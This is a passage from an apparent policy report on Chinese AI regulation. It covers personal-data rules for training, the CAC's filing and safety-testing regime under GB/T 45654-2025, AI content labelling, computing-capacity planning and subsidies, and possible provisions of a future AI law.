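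Models sometimes repeat parts of their training text word for word, which is a good reason to think they contain at least some personal information, though most individual records seem impossible to recover. Neither the two laws nor the 2025 regulations directly address whether a model contains personal information. The question also matters for exports, because the thresholds depend on how many people's information is involved, and it is unclear how to count the people whose information is in a set of weights.

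### Enforcement

Police have already acted against one supplier of AI training data, although these questions remain unsettled. In September 2025, during a national campaign on network security, the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau found that a company supplying training data for generative AI had processed faces and other sensitive biometric information without the required impact assessment. Procuratorate Daily reported that local police penalised the company and ordered it to correct the problem, but the newspaper did not name the company or give the size of the penalty.

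A missing assessment is easy to prove, and the police did not have to decide whether training on faces could be lawful or what should happen to any models already trained on them. The case also shows that companies that only prepare data for others can face penalties, though we can't tell from one case how often regulators check.

Li (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, wrote in the summer that financial regulators were drafting guidelines that would prohibit banks and insurers from using personal information as training data. Banks would also need approval from their risk control committee for high-risk uses.

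A full ban would go further than the Personal Information Protection Law, which lets a bank train on customers' data if they consent. It would spare banks the problem of deletion, but could make it harder to build a model that detects fraud from customers' transactions. The effect would depend largely on how strictly regulators applied the test for anonymised data. Such data is no longer personal information, so it would presumably fall outside the ban.

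### The push for more data

While regulators restrict personal data, other parts of the government are trying to give developers more training data. The 2023 measures, which also set training duties, call for opening public data and expanding public training resources, according to Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

Public data here means data held by government bodies and other public institutions. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes a shift from publishing this data for transparency to making it economically useful. Since 2024, national policy has encouraged public bodies to authorise specialised operators to process the data and sell access to it under state supervision. Commercial users may have to pay, while use for public benefit stays free. A national registration platform to track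 what data is available began trial operation on 1 March 2025. Local governments decide which data to share first.

The government issued a separate plan for industrial data on 8 June 2026, after a week of public comment on a draft in April. The draft, which appears in CSET's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026), sets out six initiatives, including work on data labelling, quality and applications. It aims for "a number of" tested datasets in key fields by the end of 2028, a target so vague that it would be hard to miss. CSET sees the plan as a response to a growing shortage of data, especially for robots and other systems that act in the physical world.

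These policies conflict more with the Data Security Law than with privacy law. Robots can learn a great deal from records of machine temperatures or product defects, which are rarely about people. But a dataset that combines the production records of a whole industry may qualify as important data because of its scale, even if a single supplier's records do not. Its owner would then face yearly risk assessments and need the CAC's approval to send the data abroad. This will happen more often if the government succeeds in building large industrial datasets.

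### What a new law might settle

Liu Yanhong, of the China University of Political Science and Law, told Procuratorate Daily that AI legislation should define the lawful limits on obtaining, processing and using training data. Li Xueyao, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, would prefer to pursue the goals of AI legislation mainly by repeatedly amending existing laws. These are academics' proposals, and no official has said that the AI law will change the rules on personal information. What follows is inference from the existing texts.

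The easiest change would be to add a legal ground for using personal information in training. The Personal Information Protection Law allows "laws and administrative regulations" to set other grounds, so an AI law could add one without amending the existing law. The State Council could also add one by regulation, so developers might not have to wait for the AI law.

The law, however, has no general exception that would let the State Council excuse AI companies from the duty to delete personal data, so the government would probably need the legislature to limit that duty for trained models. Lawmakers could decide, for example, that a developer meets the duty by removing a person's data from future training sets and blocking the model from revealing it.

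Both changes would give developers more certainty and let regulators put less effort into consent forms that few people read. But people whose information is already online would lose protection, because a legal ground for training on anything public would leave them with little more than the right to object, usually after training had finished. Lawmakers could protect them better by keeping separate consent for sensitive information and requiring developers to remove personal details before training. Judging by the police case, they would also need to penalize developers who skip those steps, since a right to deletion does little for someone once a model has been trained on their face.

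## Algorithms: filing, safety assessment and labelling

China's data laws mostly govern what developers may put into a model. Since 2022, the CAC has relied on ministry rules to govern what an algorithm shows or generates. Chinese regulators use "algorithm" broadly, for the software that ranks videos in a feed as well as the model behind a chatbot.

The CAC chose a fast route, publishing draft rules on recommendation algorithms on 27 August 2021 (translated into English in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2021). The final version took effect about six months later. Since then, the CAC and other agencies have issued separate rules for almost every new technology or problem.

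| Subject | In force | What triggers it | Main duties | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Using algorithms to choose, rank or generate online information for users | Explain the basic logic, let users switch off personalisation, file if the service can influence public opinion | CAC with the industry, police and market regulators |
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | Generating or altering text, voices, images, video or virtual people | Label the content, file on the same test | CAC with the industry ministry and police |
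| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Offering generated content to the public in mainland China | Prevent illegal content, assess safety, file on the same test | CAC with six other agencies |
| Labels | September 2025 | Generating AI content or distributing it on a platform | Add visible and hidden labels, check uploads | CAC with the industry, police and broadcasting regulators |
| AI ethics review | Issued March 2026 | AI work that may pose ethical risks | Set up an ethics committee and review the work | Several ministries jointly |
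| Human-like companions | July 2026 | Imitating a human personality to interact emotionally with the public | Protect users from dependence and harm | CAC with four other agencies |
| AI agents | Policy document, 2026 | No binding trigger of its own | Guidance on safe use and development | Three agencies |

### What the main rules require

According to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), the recommendation rules cover five kinds of algorithm: those that generate content, personalise it, rank it, filter search results, or make scheduling decisions such as which courier gets an order. Providers must offer a mode for minors that limits content and screen time. The CAC later added a "negative list" for the algorithms of food-delivery and similar platforms and reported the first results on 8 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published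 results from implementing negative list of algorithms*.

"Deep synthesis" is the official term for making or altering content with AI, including deepfakes. Under these rules, both the companies that supply the technology and those that offer it to users must file. A company that sells voice-cloning software to an app maker must therefore itself file. Companies that offer tools for editing faces or voices must remind users to get the consent of the person they are imitating.

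The generative AI measures cover a model's output as well as its training data. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model (for example, by further training) and report the matter to regulators. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

Researchers' own institutions do most of the ethics review. Under the measures of 20 March 2026, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up a committee to review it. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that some high-risk work affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs an expert review.

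Three weeks later, on 10 April, five agencies issued the measures on human-like companions, which took effect on 15 July. The CAC's draft of December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user said they intended to kill themselves. Services would also have needed a safety assessment once they reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

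Fewer requirements apply to AI agents. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* describes agents, ethics and companions as gaps that earlier rules left. The 2026 text on agents is a policy document, so it cannot create a filing duty or a fine by itself. An agent that writes text for the public would still come under the generative AI measures.

### One filing from start to finish

The rules on recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI all require filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". A 2018 rule applies this phrase to forums, chat groups, short video, live streaming and other services through which people can express opinions or organise. In practice, regulators expect filings for most chatbots that are open to the public.

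Chinese regulators handle two kinds of filing. An algorithm filing is mostly paperwork. The provider has 10 working days after launch to submit its own details, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a description for publication. Regulators then have 30 working days to accept a complete file. A generative AI filing comes before launch and includes tests of the model. Companies filed algorithms through a separate website until 9 November 2026, when the CAC replaced it with a single system that also handles generative AI, deep synthesis and blockchain services, according to the CAC's notice that day.

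If the chatbot company in Chengdu has trained its own model and wants to open it to the public, it needs a full filing. If it were only building an app on a model that another company had already filed, it could register the app with the local office of the CAC instead. It would need neither procedure for a tool that only its own staff used.

The company then assembles its documents, which normally include an application form, a safety self-assessment, the user agreement, the instructions for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. The self-assessment takes the most work because the company has to sample its training data, test the model with questions and record how often it fails.

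The file goes to the CAC's office in Sichuan, the province where the company is based. Staff check the documents and ask the model their own questions, usually through a test account. They may send the file back for changes, for example if the model answers a political question in a way they find unacceptable. Once they are satisfied, they pass it to the CAC in Beijing, which can test the model again before it accepts the filing. The 2023 measures don't describe this testing in detail or set a deadline for it, so a company cannot predict when it will be able to launch.

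If the CAC accepts the filing, it gives the service a number and adds it to a public list. According to the latest list, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the company's app and any other app built on the model must then show the model's name and number prominently, either in the app or on its product page. The company can then launch the chatbot.

After the filing is accepted, the company remains responsible for what the chatbot generates, and regulators can penalize the company if the chatbot later produces illegal content. The national test standard calls for a new internal assessment after every important update. This matters more as developers release models faster, because a model may change considerably within months of its filing.

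Foreign brands can go through the process too. In July 2026, the CAC announced the filings of seven services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence, according to 网信北京's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026).

### What the test measures

Developers use the standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, for their self-assessment. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction says that it supports filing and registration, and a company that used an easier test would probably have trouble convincing the CAC. Its unusually long list of drafting organisations includes Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, so some of the companies that have to pass the test helped write it.

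The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include subverting the state, separatism, harming the national image and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property. Seven concern the rights of other people, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

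The main sample sizes and pass rates below come from the English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| People check training data | 4,000 items each for text, images, audio and video | At least 96% acceptable |
| Software checks training data | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| People check the model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
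| Software checks the model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Developers must draw these questions from larger banks. The bank for testing answers must contain at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. The two banks for testing refusals must contain at least 500 questions each. Developers must update all three banks at least monthly. They must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

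Before collecting data from a website or other source, a developer must check a sample of the data. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer may not use that source. After collecting the data, the developer must check it again and filter any data kept.

The test includes questions that a model should answer, some of them about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore can't pass by having its model refuse to discuss politics, and has to train it to give at least some political answers that an official would accept.

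The pass rate for answers is fairly lenient, since up to 100 of 1,000 answers may contain one of the risks. The sample is also small enough that a model whose answers are acceptable only 89% of the time would pass a test of 1,000 random questions by luck about one time in six. For an ordinary chatbot, this margin matters less than the choice of questions, which the developer writes. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a sensible way to fix known faults, but a high score may then partly reflect practice on similar questions. Officials can correct for this by asking their own questions, as long as developers cannot predict those questions.

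### How many services have filed

According to the CAC's notices, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and another 955 apps or functions had registered by 31 October 2026. MLex covers the end of 2025 in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). 第一财经 covers June in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and August in *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

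| Date | Filed services | Registered apps and functions |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings rose slowly, from 120 in May and June to 124 in July and August and 133 in September and October, while registrations rose from 68 to 133 to 224. More companies now seem to be building on models that someone else has filed, which is cheaper and avoids the full test. If this continues, the safety of many apps will depend on tests of a much smaller number of models.

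These figures do not include algorithm filings, which the CAC publishes in separate lists. Adding the two together would count some products twice, because one chatbot can need both.

Only one of the services in the September and October list was a human-like companion, even though this type of product had just received its own rules. But many companion apps may have filed earlier as ordinary chatbots or use another company's model, so the figure is a poor measure of how many comply.

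### Visible and hidden labels

Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content in two ways. One is a visible label that tells the audience AI generated the content. For text, it can be a note at the beginning or end. An image needs a readable mark, and a video needs one on its opening frame and near the player. For audio, the provider can use a spoken notice or a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. The rules for visible labels apply mainly to content that could confuse or mislead the public.

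The hidden label is in the file's metadata, which is information stored with the file that people do not normally see. It records that AI generated the content, along with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The labelling measures also encourage providers to add digital watermarks, which are harder to remove because they are part of the image or sound itself.

Platforms that distribute content must check for these labels. If the metadata shows that a video is AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares that the video is AI-generated, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the video as suspected AI content. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and check their labelling documents.

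When a user generates a fake video of a flooded street, the generator adds a visible label and a hidden one in the metadata. If the user crops out the visible label before posting the video on a short-video app, the platform can still read the metadata and restore the warning. If the user instead films the screen with a second phone, the new file has no hidden label, and the platform has to rely on detection software. The rules forbid people from maliciously removing or hiding labels, but the platform may never learn who did it.

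A provider may also lawfully supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it, for example to use an image in a film. The hidden label stays in the file. The provider must explain the user's duties in an agreement and keep records for at least six months.

Most of the evidence on compliance comes from enforcement. In February 2026 the CAC took action against accounts spreading false AI content without labels, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). In July it announced that regulators had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million illegal items in the first phase of a broader campaign against the misuse of AI, according to the monthly's July issue.

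Companies had filed or registered fewer than 1,600 generative AI services and apps by the end of June. The campaign involved far more products, which suggests that many AI products operate outside the filing system. This is not certain, because the campaign may have counted small chatbots and plug-ins separately, and some products probably broke other rules.

None of these figures measures the share of AI content that is labelled. Measuring it would require knowing which unlabelled posts were made with AI, and detection software cannot identify them reliably. In the Renmin University report *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对*, Yang Dong, Li Mingxuan and colleagues (2026) treat identifying AI content as one of three main problems for regulators. The other two are missing rules for new kinds of platform and the difficulty of assigning responsibility for harm. For now, labelling probably works best when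 people use mainstream tools and have no reason to hide that they used AI.

### Where the rules fall short

Each set of rules covers a technology or use, so a product that combines several can fall under many sets of rules. On 3 April 2026, a week before the companion measures came out, the CAC published draft measures on "digital virtual humans", which Han Kun lists among that month's new rules. An animated character that comforts lonely people could soon be subject to those measures as well as the rules on deep synthesis, generative AI, labels and companions.

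Definitions based on a product's use can also be vague. The draft companion measures covered services that interact with people emotionally while imitating human personality and ways of communicating. In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (2026), Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei of Han Kun say that the phrase "emotional interaction" may need further clarification. The phrase clearly covers a virtual girlfriend, but it is much less clear whether it covers a tutoring app that cheers up a frustrated student.

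Separate rules can take effect quickly. The CAC had its measures on AI companions in force within seven months of publishing a draft, and adding them to a general law that quickly would have been much harder. Separate rules can also be more specific. For example, a reminder to take a break makes sense for a virtual friend but would be a nuisance in software that translates contracts.

A more serious gap is that most of the rules apply only to services for the public. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that the draft companion measures left out companies' internal use and products for overseas users. The generative AI measures have a similar limit. A developer could therefore train a very capable model and use it only for its own research without having to file it or put it through the CAC's tests. A model used only inside a company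 can still cause harm, for instance by helping staff break into other companies' networks. The limit made sense when regulators mainly worried about what chatbots told the public.

The test standard has the same bias towards content. Its list of 31 risks does not specifically include a model's ability to plan a cyberattack or help make a biological weapon, although some harmful answers on these subjects would fall under the broad headings of national security and illegal content. A developer can pass without measuring how much its model would help a skilled attacker. The ethics measures may partly fill this gap, because they apply to risky AI work whether or not the public uses the result. But a company's own committee has less reason than an outside regulator to stop a profitable project.

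The texts also rank low in China's legal hierarchy. Jia and Long point out that the CAC had to base its companion measures on other laws because there was no AI statute. The draft cited five laws and three State Council regulations, from the Civil Code to rules protecting minors online. These give regulators many ways to punish illegal content or misuse of personal data, but far fewer to punish a company that has only failed to file, because fines in ministry rules are limited.

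### Moving the duties to a higher rank

The government has already proposed moving some of these duties into a State Council regulation. On 3 July 2026 the CAC published a second draft revision of the Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services, which date from 2000. Of the projects on the State Council's main list, this revision seemed the most relevant to algorithms. The draft would expand the Measures from 27 articles to 94, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026). Public comment closed on 2 August.

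The draft has a section on "intelligent information services", meaning online services that use AI. Providers would have to manage and label AI-generated content, and nobody could maliciously remove, alter or forge a label. Platforms could not use algorithms to suppress information, manipulate trending lists or avoid supervision. Providers could not force people to use AI services, according to the CAC's summary in 第一财经. The draft also covers the rights of platform workers and the response to major AI safety risks.

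It would require services that can influence public opinion to carry out safety assessments "in accordance with relevant state provisions", so the CAC's own rules would probably continue to supply the details. The main change would be a firmer legal basis for those rules.

The draft would also add stronger penalties, with a list of serious offenders whom regulators could restrict or ban from offering online services. The legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng told the state broadcaster CCTV that this would help stop offenders from starting again under a new company name (*涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见*, 2026).

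The new AI law could turn AI filing into a licence, although the official descriptions of the draft do not mention this and no official has proposed it. It could also require developers to file powerful models that they only use internally.

A higher rank would make the rules harder to challenge in court. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, judges must apply laws and State Council regulations but only "refer to" ministry rules, so they can decline to apply a ministry rule that conflicts with a higher-ranking one. A company challenging a penalty could no longer ask the court to do this if its duty came from a law or a State Council regulation.

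A company that could not get its model approved would gain more if filing became a licence. The Administrative Licensing Law would normally give regulators 20 working days to decide, with a possible extension of ten. They would have to give written reasons for a refusal, and the company could sue if they refused or missed the deadline. At present, a local office can keep returning a file with more questions, and it is less clear what decision the company could challenge.

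Even then, companies might wait months. The time regulators spend on technical tests and expert reviews does not count towards the licensing deadline, and testing is a large part of an AI filing. To make approvals predictable, a law would have to set a separate time limit for the tests.

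## Computing capacity: plans and subsidies more than statutes

AI developers need computing capacity, meaning chips, data centres and the networks that connect them, before they have a model to file. There appears to be no national statute specifically on computing capacity, and neither of the 2026 legislative plans lists one. Data centres are covered by general laws on energy, telecommunications and cybersecurity. Beyond that, officials rely on plans, electricity policy and subsidies, because they mainly want China to build more capacity and leave less of it idle.

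### What the five-year plan can require

The Law on National Development Plans is the closest thing to a statutory basis. Wei (2026) traces its text through three drafts to its adoption by the legislature on 12 March 2026, the day it took effect. Ministries and local governments must now make their own arrangements in line with the national five-year plan, and central funds go first to the plan's major projects, as Jernite and colleagues explain. These duties fall on government bodies, so a city can cite the plan when it pays for a data centre but can't use it to make a private company build one.

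In the plan for 2026 to 2030, the government commits to a national computing network, a platform to monitor and allocate capacity, common technical standards, and lower costs for smaller firms. None of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures computing capacity. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) set that target separately. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. The ministry could presumably change its target without the legislature's approval, which is required to change the plan.

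### Moving data centres west

In 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算), a programme to move data-centre work from eastern cities to western provinces with cheap renewable power. Electricity accounts for 60–70% of a data centre's operating costs, according to the credit-rating agency Dagong. In Zhongwei, on the edge of the Tengger Desert, a 500-megawatt solar plant supplies a nearby computing park through four dedicated lines. A China Mobile manager said the site saves 100 million yuan a year on electricity compared with the east coast (Guiyang Daily, 2026).

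Distance matters little for training a model, which can take weeks, but more for services that must respond instantly. The five-year plan therefore still allows moderate building in places that need fast responses.

The programme relies on eight national hubs, which held nearly 90% of China's AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). This figure does not show how much work has moved west, because the hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Private investment seems to be following the cheap power. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* puts Inner Mongolia's signed AI computing projects at around 27 billion US dollars. The AI developer DeepSeek reportedly plans a site of roughly one gigawatt there, and part of it could open in late 2027 or early 2028.

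### Energy rules

Data centres could use more than 700 billion kilowatt-hours a year by 2030, about 5% of China's electricity, in a high-growth forecast that the analyst Xiao Yao (2026) cites. In May 2026 the National Energy Administration and three other agencies issued an action plan to coordinate the locations of computing hubs and large renewable energy bases, according to GMT8 Press' *Four departments* (2026). New data centres in the hubs must get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources. Dagong notes that officials have strengthened the wording of this policy from "strive" to "ensure".

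Limits on energy use have a firmer legal basis because some of the relevant standards are mandatory. Shanghai's economy and information technology commission included computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks (server cabinets) in its 2026 inspections.

Officials often measure a data centre's efficiency by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity it uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. China's average was 1.42 in mid-2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025). For every 100 units of electricity used for computing, another 42 went to cooling and other overheads. PUE does not measure whether the chips are doing useful work, so a data centre with a low PUE can still be half empty.

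### The national computing network

Local governments and companies built many data centres separately, with different chips and technical standards. Some customers therefore cannot find capacity while machines elsewhere stand idle. The national computing network is meant to connect these sites so that customers can use distant capacity on demand. Its monitoring and allocation platform covers about 70% of the country's AI computing resources, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). In May 2026 the National Data Administration promised to build the network faster (Cheng, *China to speed up development of nationwide computing network*, 2026).

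Under a related action plan on computing interconnection, MIIT aims by the end of 2026 to connect the "public computing resources" of China's leading providers and have a fairly complete set of technical standards and identifiers. By 2028, it aims to connect most public capacity nationwide. "Public" here seems to mean capacity offered to outside customers, whether a company or the state owns it.

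Some evidence suggests that pooling helps. A vice-president of the company that runs a core site in Zhengzhou told reporters that shifting work between centres had raised use of the whole network from under 50% to full load. This is the operator's own account, and a new site may also fill up because demand is growing. Cheaper connections also help. Renting a high-speed link between regions could once cost more than a million yuan a year but now costs 200,000 to 300,000, according to the China Securities Journal (2026).

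### From a planned data centre to a paying customer

Officials have most influence before a data centre opens. The table below shows the usual steps, though local practice varies.

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Choose the region | The NDRC, the National Data Administration and other agencies plan the hubs, and local governments attract projects to them |
| Approve the project and its energy use | Usually the local development and reform commission |
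| Build the site and buy chips | The owner, often a telecoms operator, cloud company or local state-owned company |
| License the business to sell data-centre services | MIIT or its provincial offices |
| List capacity on a public platform | The owner applies, and the local data and telecoms authorities decide |
| Agree a price and rent the capacity | The owner and the customer |
| Subsidise the customer | The local government |

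In Gansu, for example, workers are building the first phase of a computing centre in Qingyang, one of the programme's main sites. When finished, it will have room for more than 8,800 high-density racks and supply 108 EFLOPS, according to Guiyang Daily. The owner could rent out this capacity directly or also list it on a public platform.

In a 2026 notice, Shanghai's data bureau and telecoms regulator invited companies to join the city's platforms. Suppliers must report the type and amount of capacity they have, connect it as required and provide stable service, normally for at least a year. Customers need a clear use for the capacity. Applying is voluntary, and the notice cites policy documents as its basis.

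If the chatbot company in Chengdu suddenly needed more chips for training, it could ask a provider on such a platform. Guiyang Daily reported that staff at a data centre in nearby Jianyang used a regional platform to match one technology company's urgent request with idle capacity. The chatbot company could also go directly to Alibaba or Huawei.

### Vouchers for smaller firms

Many local governments subsidise customers' computing bills with vouchers. A company typically rents capacity from an approved provider, and the government pays part of the cost, up to a limit. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for computing vouchers, and another 20 million yuan for vouchers to use AI models (Lian, 2026). Jiujiang, a city in the south-east, offers computing subsidies and rewards for electricity use (Zhang and Xu, 2026).

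Vouchers suit a firm that needs a few chips for a few weeks and cannot afford its own data centre. But 50 million yuan is only about 7 million US dollars, far too little to affect the cost of training a leading model. Vouchers also do not relieve a shortage of chips, and may raise prices if suppliers have no spare capacity. Tencent's president said the company's capital spending in 2025 was below plan mainly because it could not buy enough graphics processors, according to the China Securities Journal.

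### The push for very large clusters

Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips placed close together in a cluster, rather than spread across scattered sites. The chips constantly exchange results, and slow connections would leave them idle. At the end of 2025, China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips, according to MIIT figures that Xiao cites.

The government's language on clusters has become firmer. In the five-year plan, the government promised only to study the case for building "ultra-large-scale" clusters, although its work report from the same month listed them among its infrastructure projects. On 29 June 2026 the State Council called for faster construction, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026). The published account of the meeting gives no size, budget or deadline.

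### How much capacity China has

Official totals cover "intelligent computing", the capacity suited to AI. The table's first figure comes from Huanqiu, and the next two come from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The June 2026 figure comes from Internet Info Agency, and the latest comes from Zhou and Zhao's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026).

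| Date | Official total, in EFLOPS |
|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 |
| End of June 2026 | 2,400 |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800 |

The latest total is 146% higher than a year earlier. Capacity would need to grow by only about 37% a year to reach the 2030 target, so the ministry is either being cautious or expects growth to slow sharply. The small rise between June and September 2026 may indicate slower growth, but the June figure came from the head of a data institute and the September figure from MIIT, and their methods may differ.

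These totals measure the peak speed of the installed machines, not how much of the time they are in use. They also depend on the number format. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so the same chip scores higher in 16-bit format than in 32-bit. According to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), an earlier target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025 used 32-bit numbers. Official announcements often leave out the format. The website 0dev lists a July 2026 total as 16-bit, but this is weak evidence that the whole series uses that format.

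The research group Epoch AI instead estimates the capacity of individual sites from satellite images, cooling equipment, company statements and the supply of chips. Its *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre near Hohhot has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that Epoch calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit format by that of an H100. The measure leaves out differences in memory, networking and software, which can matter a great deal in training.

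Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The 7% figure compares two sites, not the total capacity of China and the US. It is likely to change soon, because Epoch expects another building to raise Horinger to 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December.

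By a rough conversion, China's official total equals about 2.6 million H100s if it is based on 16-bit numbers, or half that if it is based on 8-bit numbers. Horinger has about 3% of the total in the first case and about 6% in the second. Colossus 2 alone would equal about 45% or almost 90% of the total, respectively. This uncertainty would cause problems for a law that set duties by computing capacity, unless the law also specified the unit.

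### What a law could add

On 31 July, the NDRC promised both an AI law and less waste in building computing infrastructure, according to MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026). It is not known whether the AI law will deal with computing capacity, so the options below are inferred from gaps in current policy.

The law could require providers to report their public capacity and connect it to the national network, which ministries probably could not require on their own. Planners would then know which capacity is idle before approving another data centre. But a provider may not want competitors to learn how much of its capacity is unsold, and connecting a site does not make its chips work with a customer's software. Fang Lei, an executive at a computing provider, told the China Securities Journal that customers should combine capacity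 from different companies themselves, because they care most about the cost. The government could start by making connection a condition of subsidies, which would not need a new law.

Fair access to computing would matter most to developers who rent it from a rival. Alibaba both sells computing and develops models, so it could favour its own team when chips are short. The Anti-Monopoly Law already restricts dominant companies, but dominance may be hard to prove in this market. Jernite and colleagues describe Alibaba as the leader in AI cloud services and say ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu also hold significant shares. An AI law could ban unfair refusals to supply without requiring proof of dominance. It would have to let providers keep some capacity for themselves, or they would have less reason to build it.

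A statute could also let planners reject a data centre because a region already has too many. At present they can limit oversupply indirectly, through energy reviews, land and funding. But officials could misjudge demand, because AI use has grown so fast that a site that looks unnecessary when planners review it may be full by the time it opens.

Operators may also need clearer security duties, such as backup power, tested recovery plans and checks on who rents large amounts of capacity. Dagong warns that a power or network failure during training can waste a lot of computing and data. Existing cybersecurity rules cover some of these duties, especially for critical infrastructure.

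### Computing as a trigger for safety duties

All of these options would treat computing capacity as a resource to build, share or protect. A law can also use the amount of computing that went into training a model to decide whether it needs stricter safety checks. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk.

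The EU threshold refers to the total number of calculations used to train a model, while EFLOPS measures how many a machine can do each second. If all of Horinger's chips worked together on one model in 16-bit format, at 40% of their peak speed, they would reach 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in less than four days. This figure is idealised because the buildings may not work as a single cluster.

No official Chinese text appears to propose a specific computing threshold for stricter safety duties. The closest is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024. It recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold" and requiring protections throughout their life cycle. The framework is not binding and does not give a number for the threshold. The 2026 five-year plan proposes grading AI applications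 and building a system to assess models' capabilities, but does not mention a threshold based on training compute.

A threshold based on the number of calculations used in training could cover the internal models that China's filing rules mostly miss. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, so regulators could ask for safety tests before anyone uses the model. But computing is only a rough guide to danger. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer calculations, and some of those models would fall below a fixed limit. A sensible law could use the threshold to decide which models to test first, then base the stricter duties on the results.

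Regulators would also need to know about large training runs. The national computing network may help them find sites that could host one, but a list of available capacity doesn't show what a customer is training. Regulators would learn that only if the law required reports from developers or the data centres that rent to them.

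## Intellectual property and rights in data

The State Council's fourth area, "property rights", is wide enough to cover rights in both the text, pictures and datasets used to train AI models and the output of those models. Who holds these rights is much less clear than who owns the chips in a data centre. The last major revision of China's Copyright Law took effect in June 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so courts have had to apply older rules to AI.

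On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published its first general guidance on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* ("the Opinions"). Five of its 24 articles deal with intellectual property, and the court based them on existing statutes. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document* classes the Opinions as a policy document. They rank below a formal judicial interpretation, which judges can cite as a basis for their rulings, but lower courts will probably follow them. The drafters could not agree on whether training on copyrighted works without permission is lawful or whether copyright protects what an AI generates, so they left both questions out.

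### May a developer train on copyrighted works?

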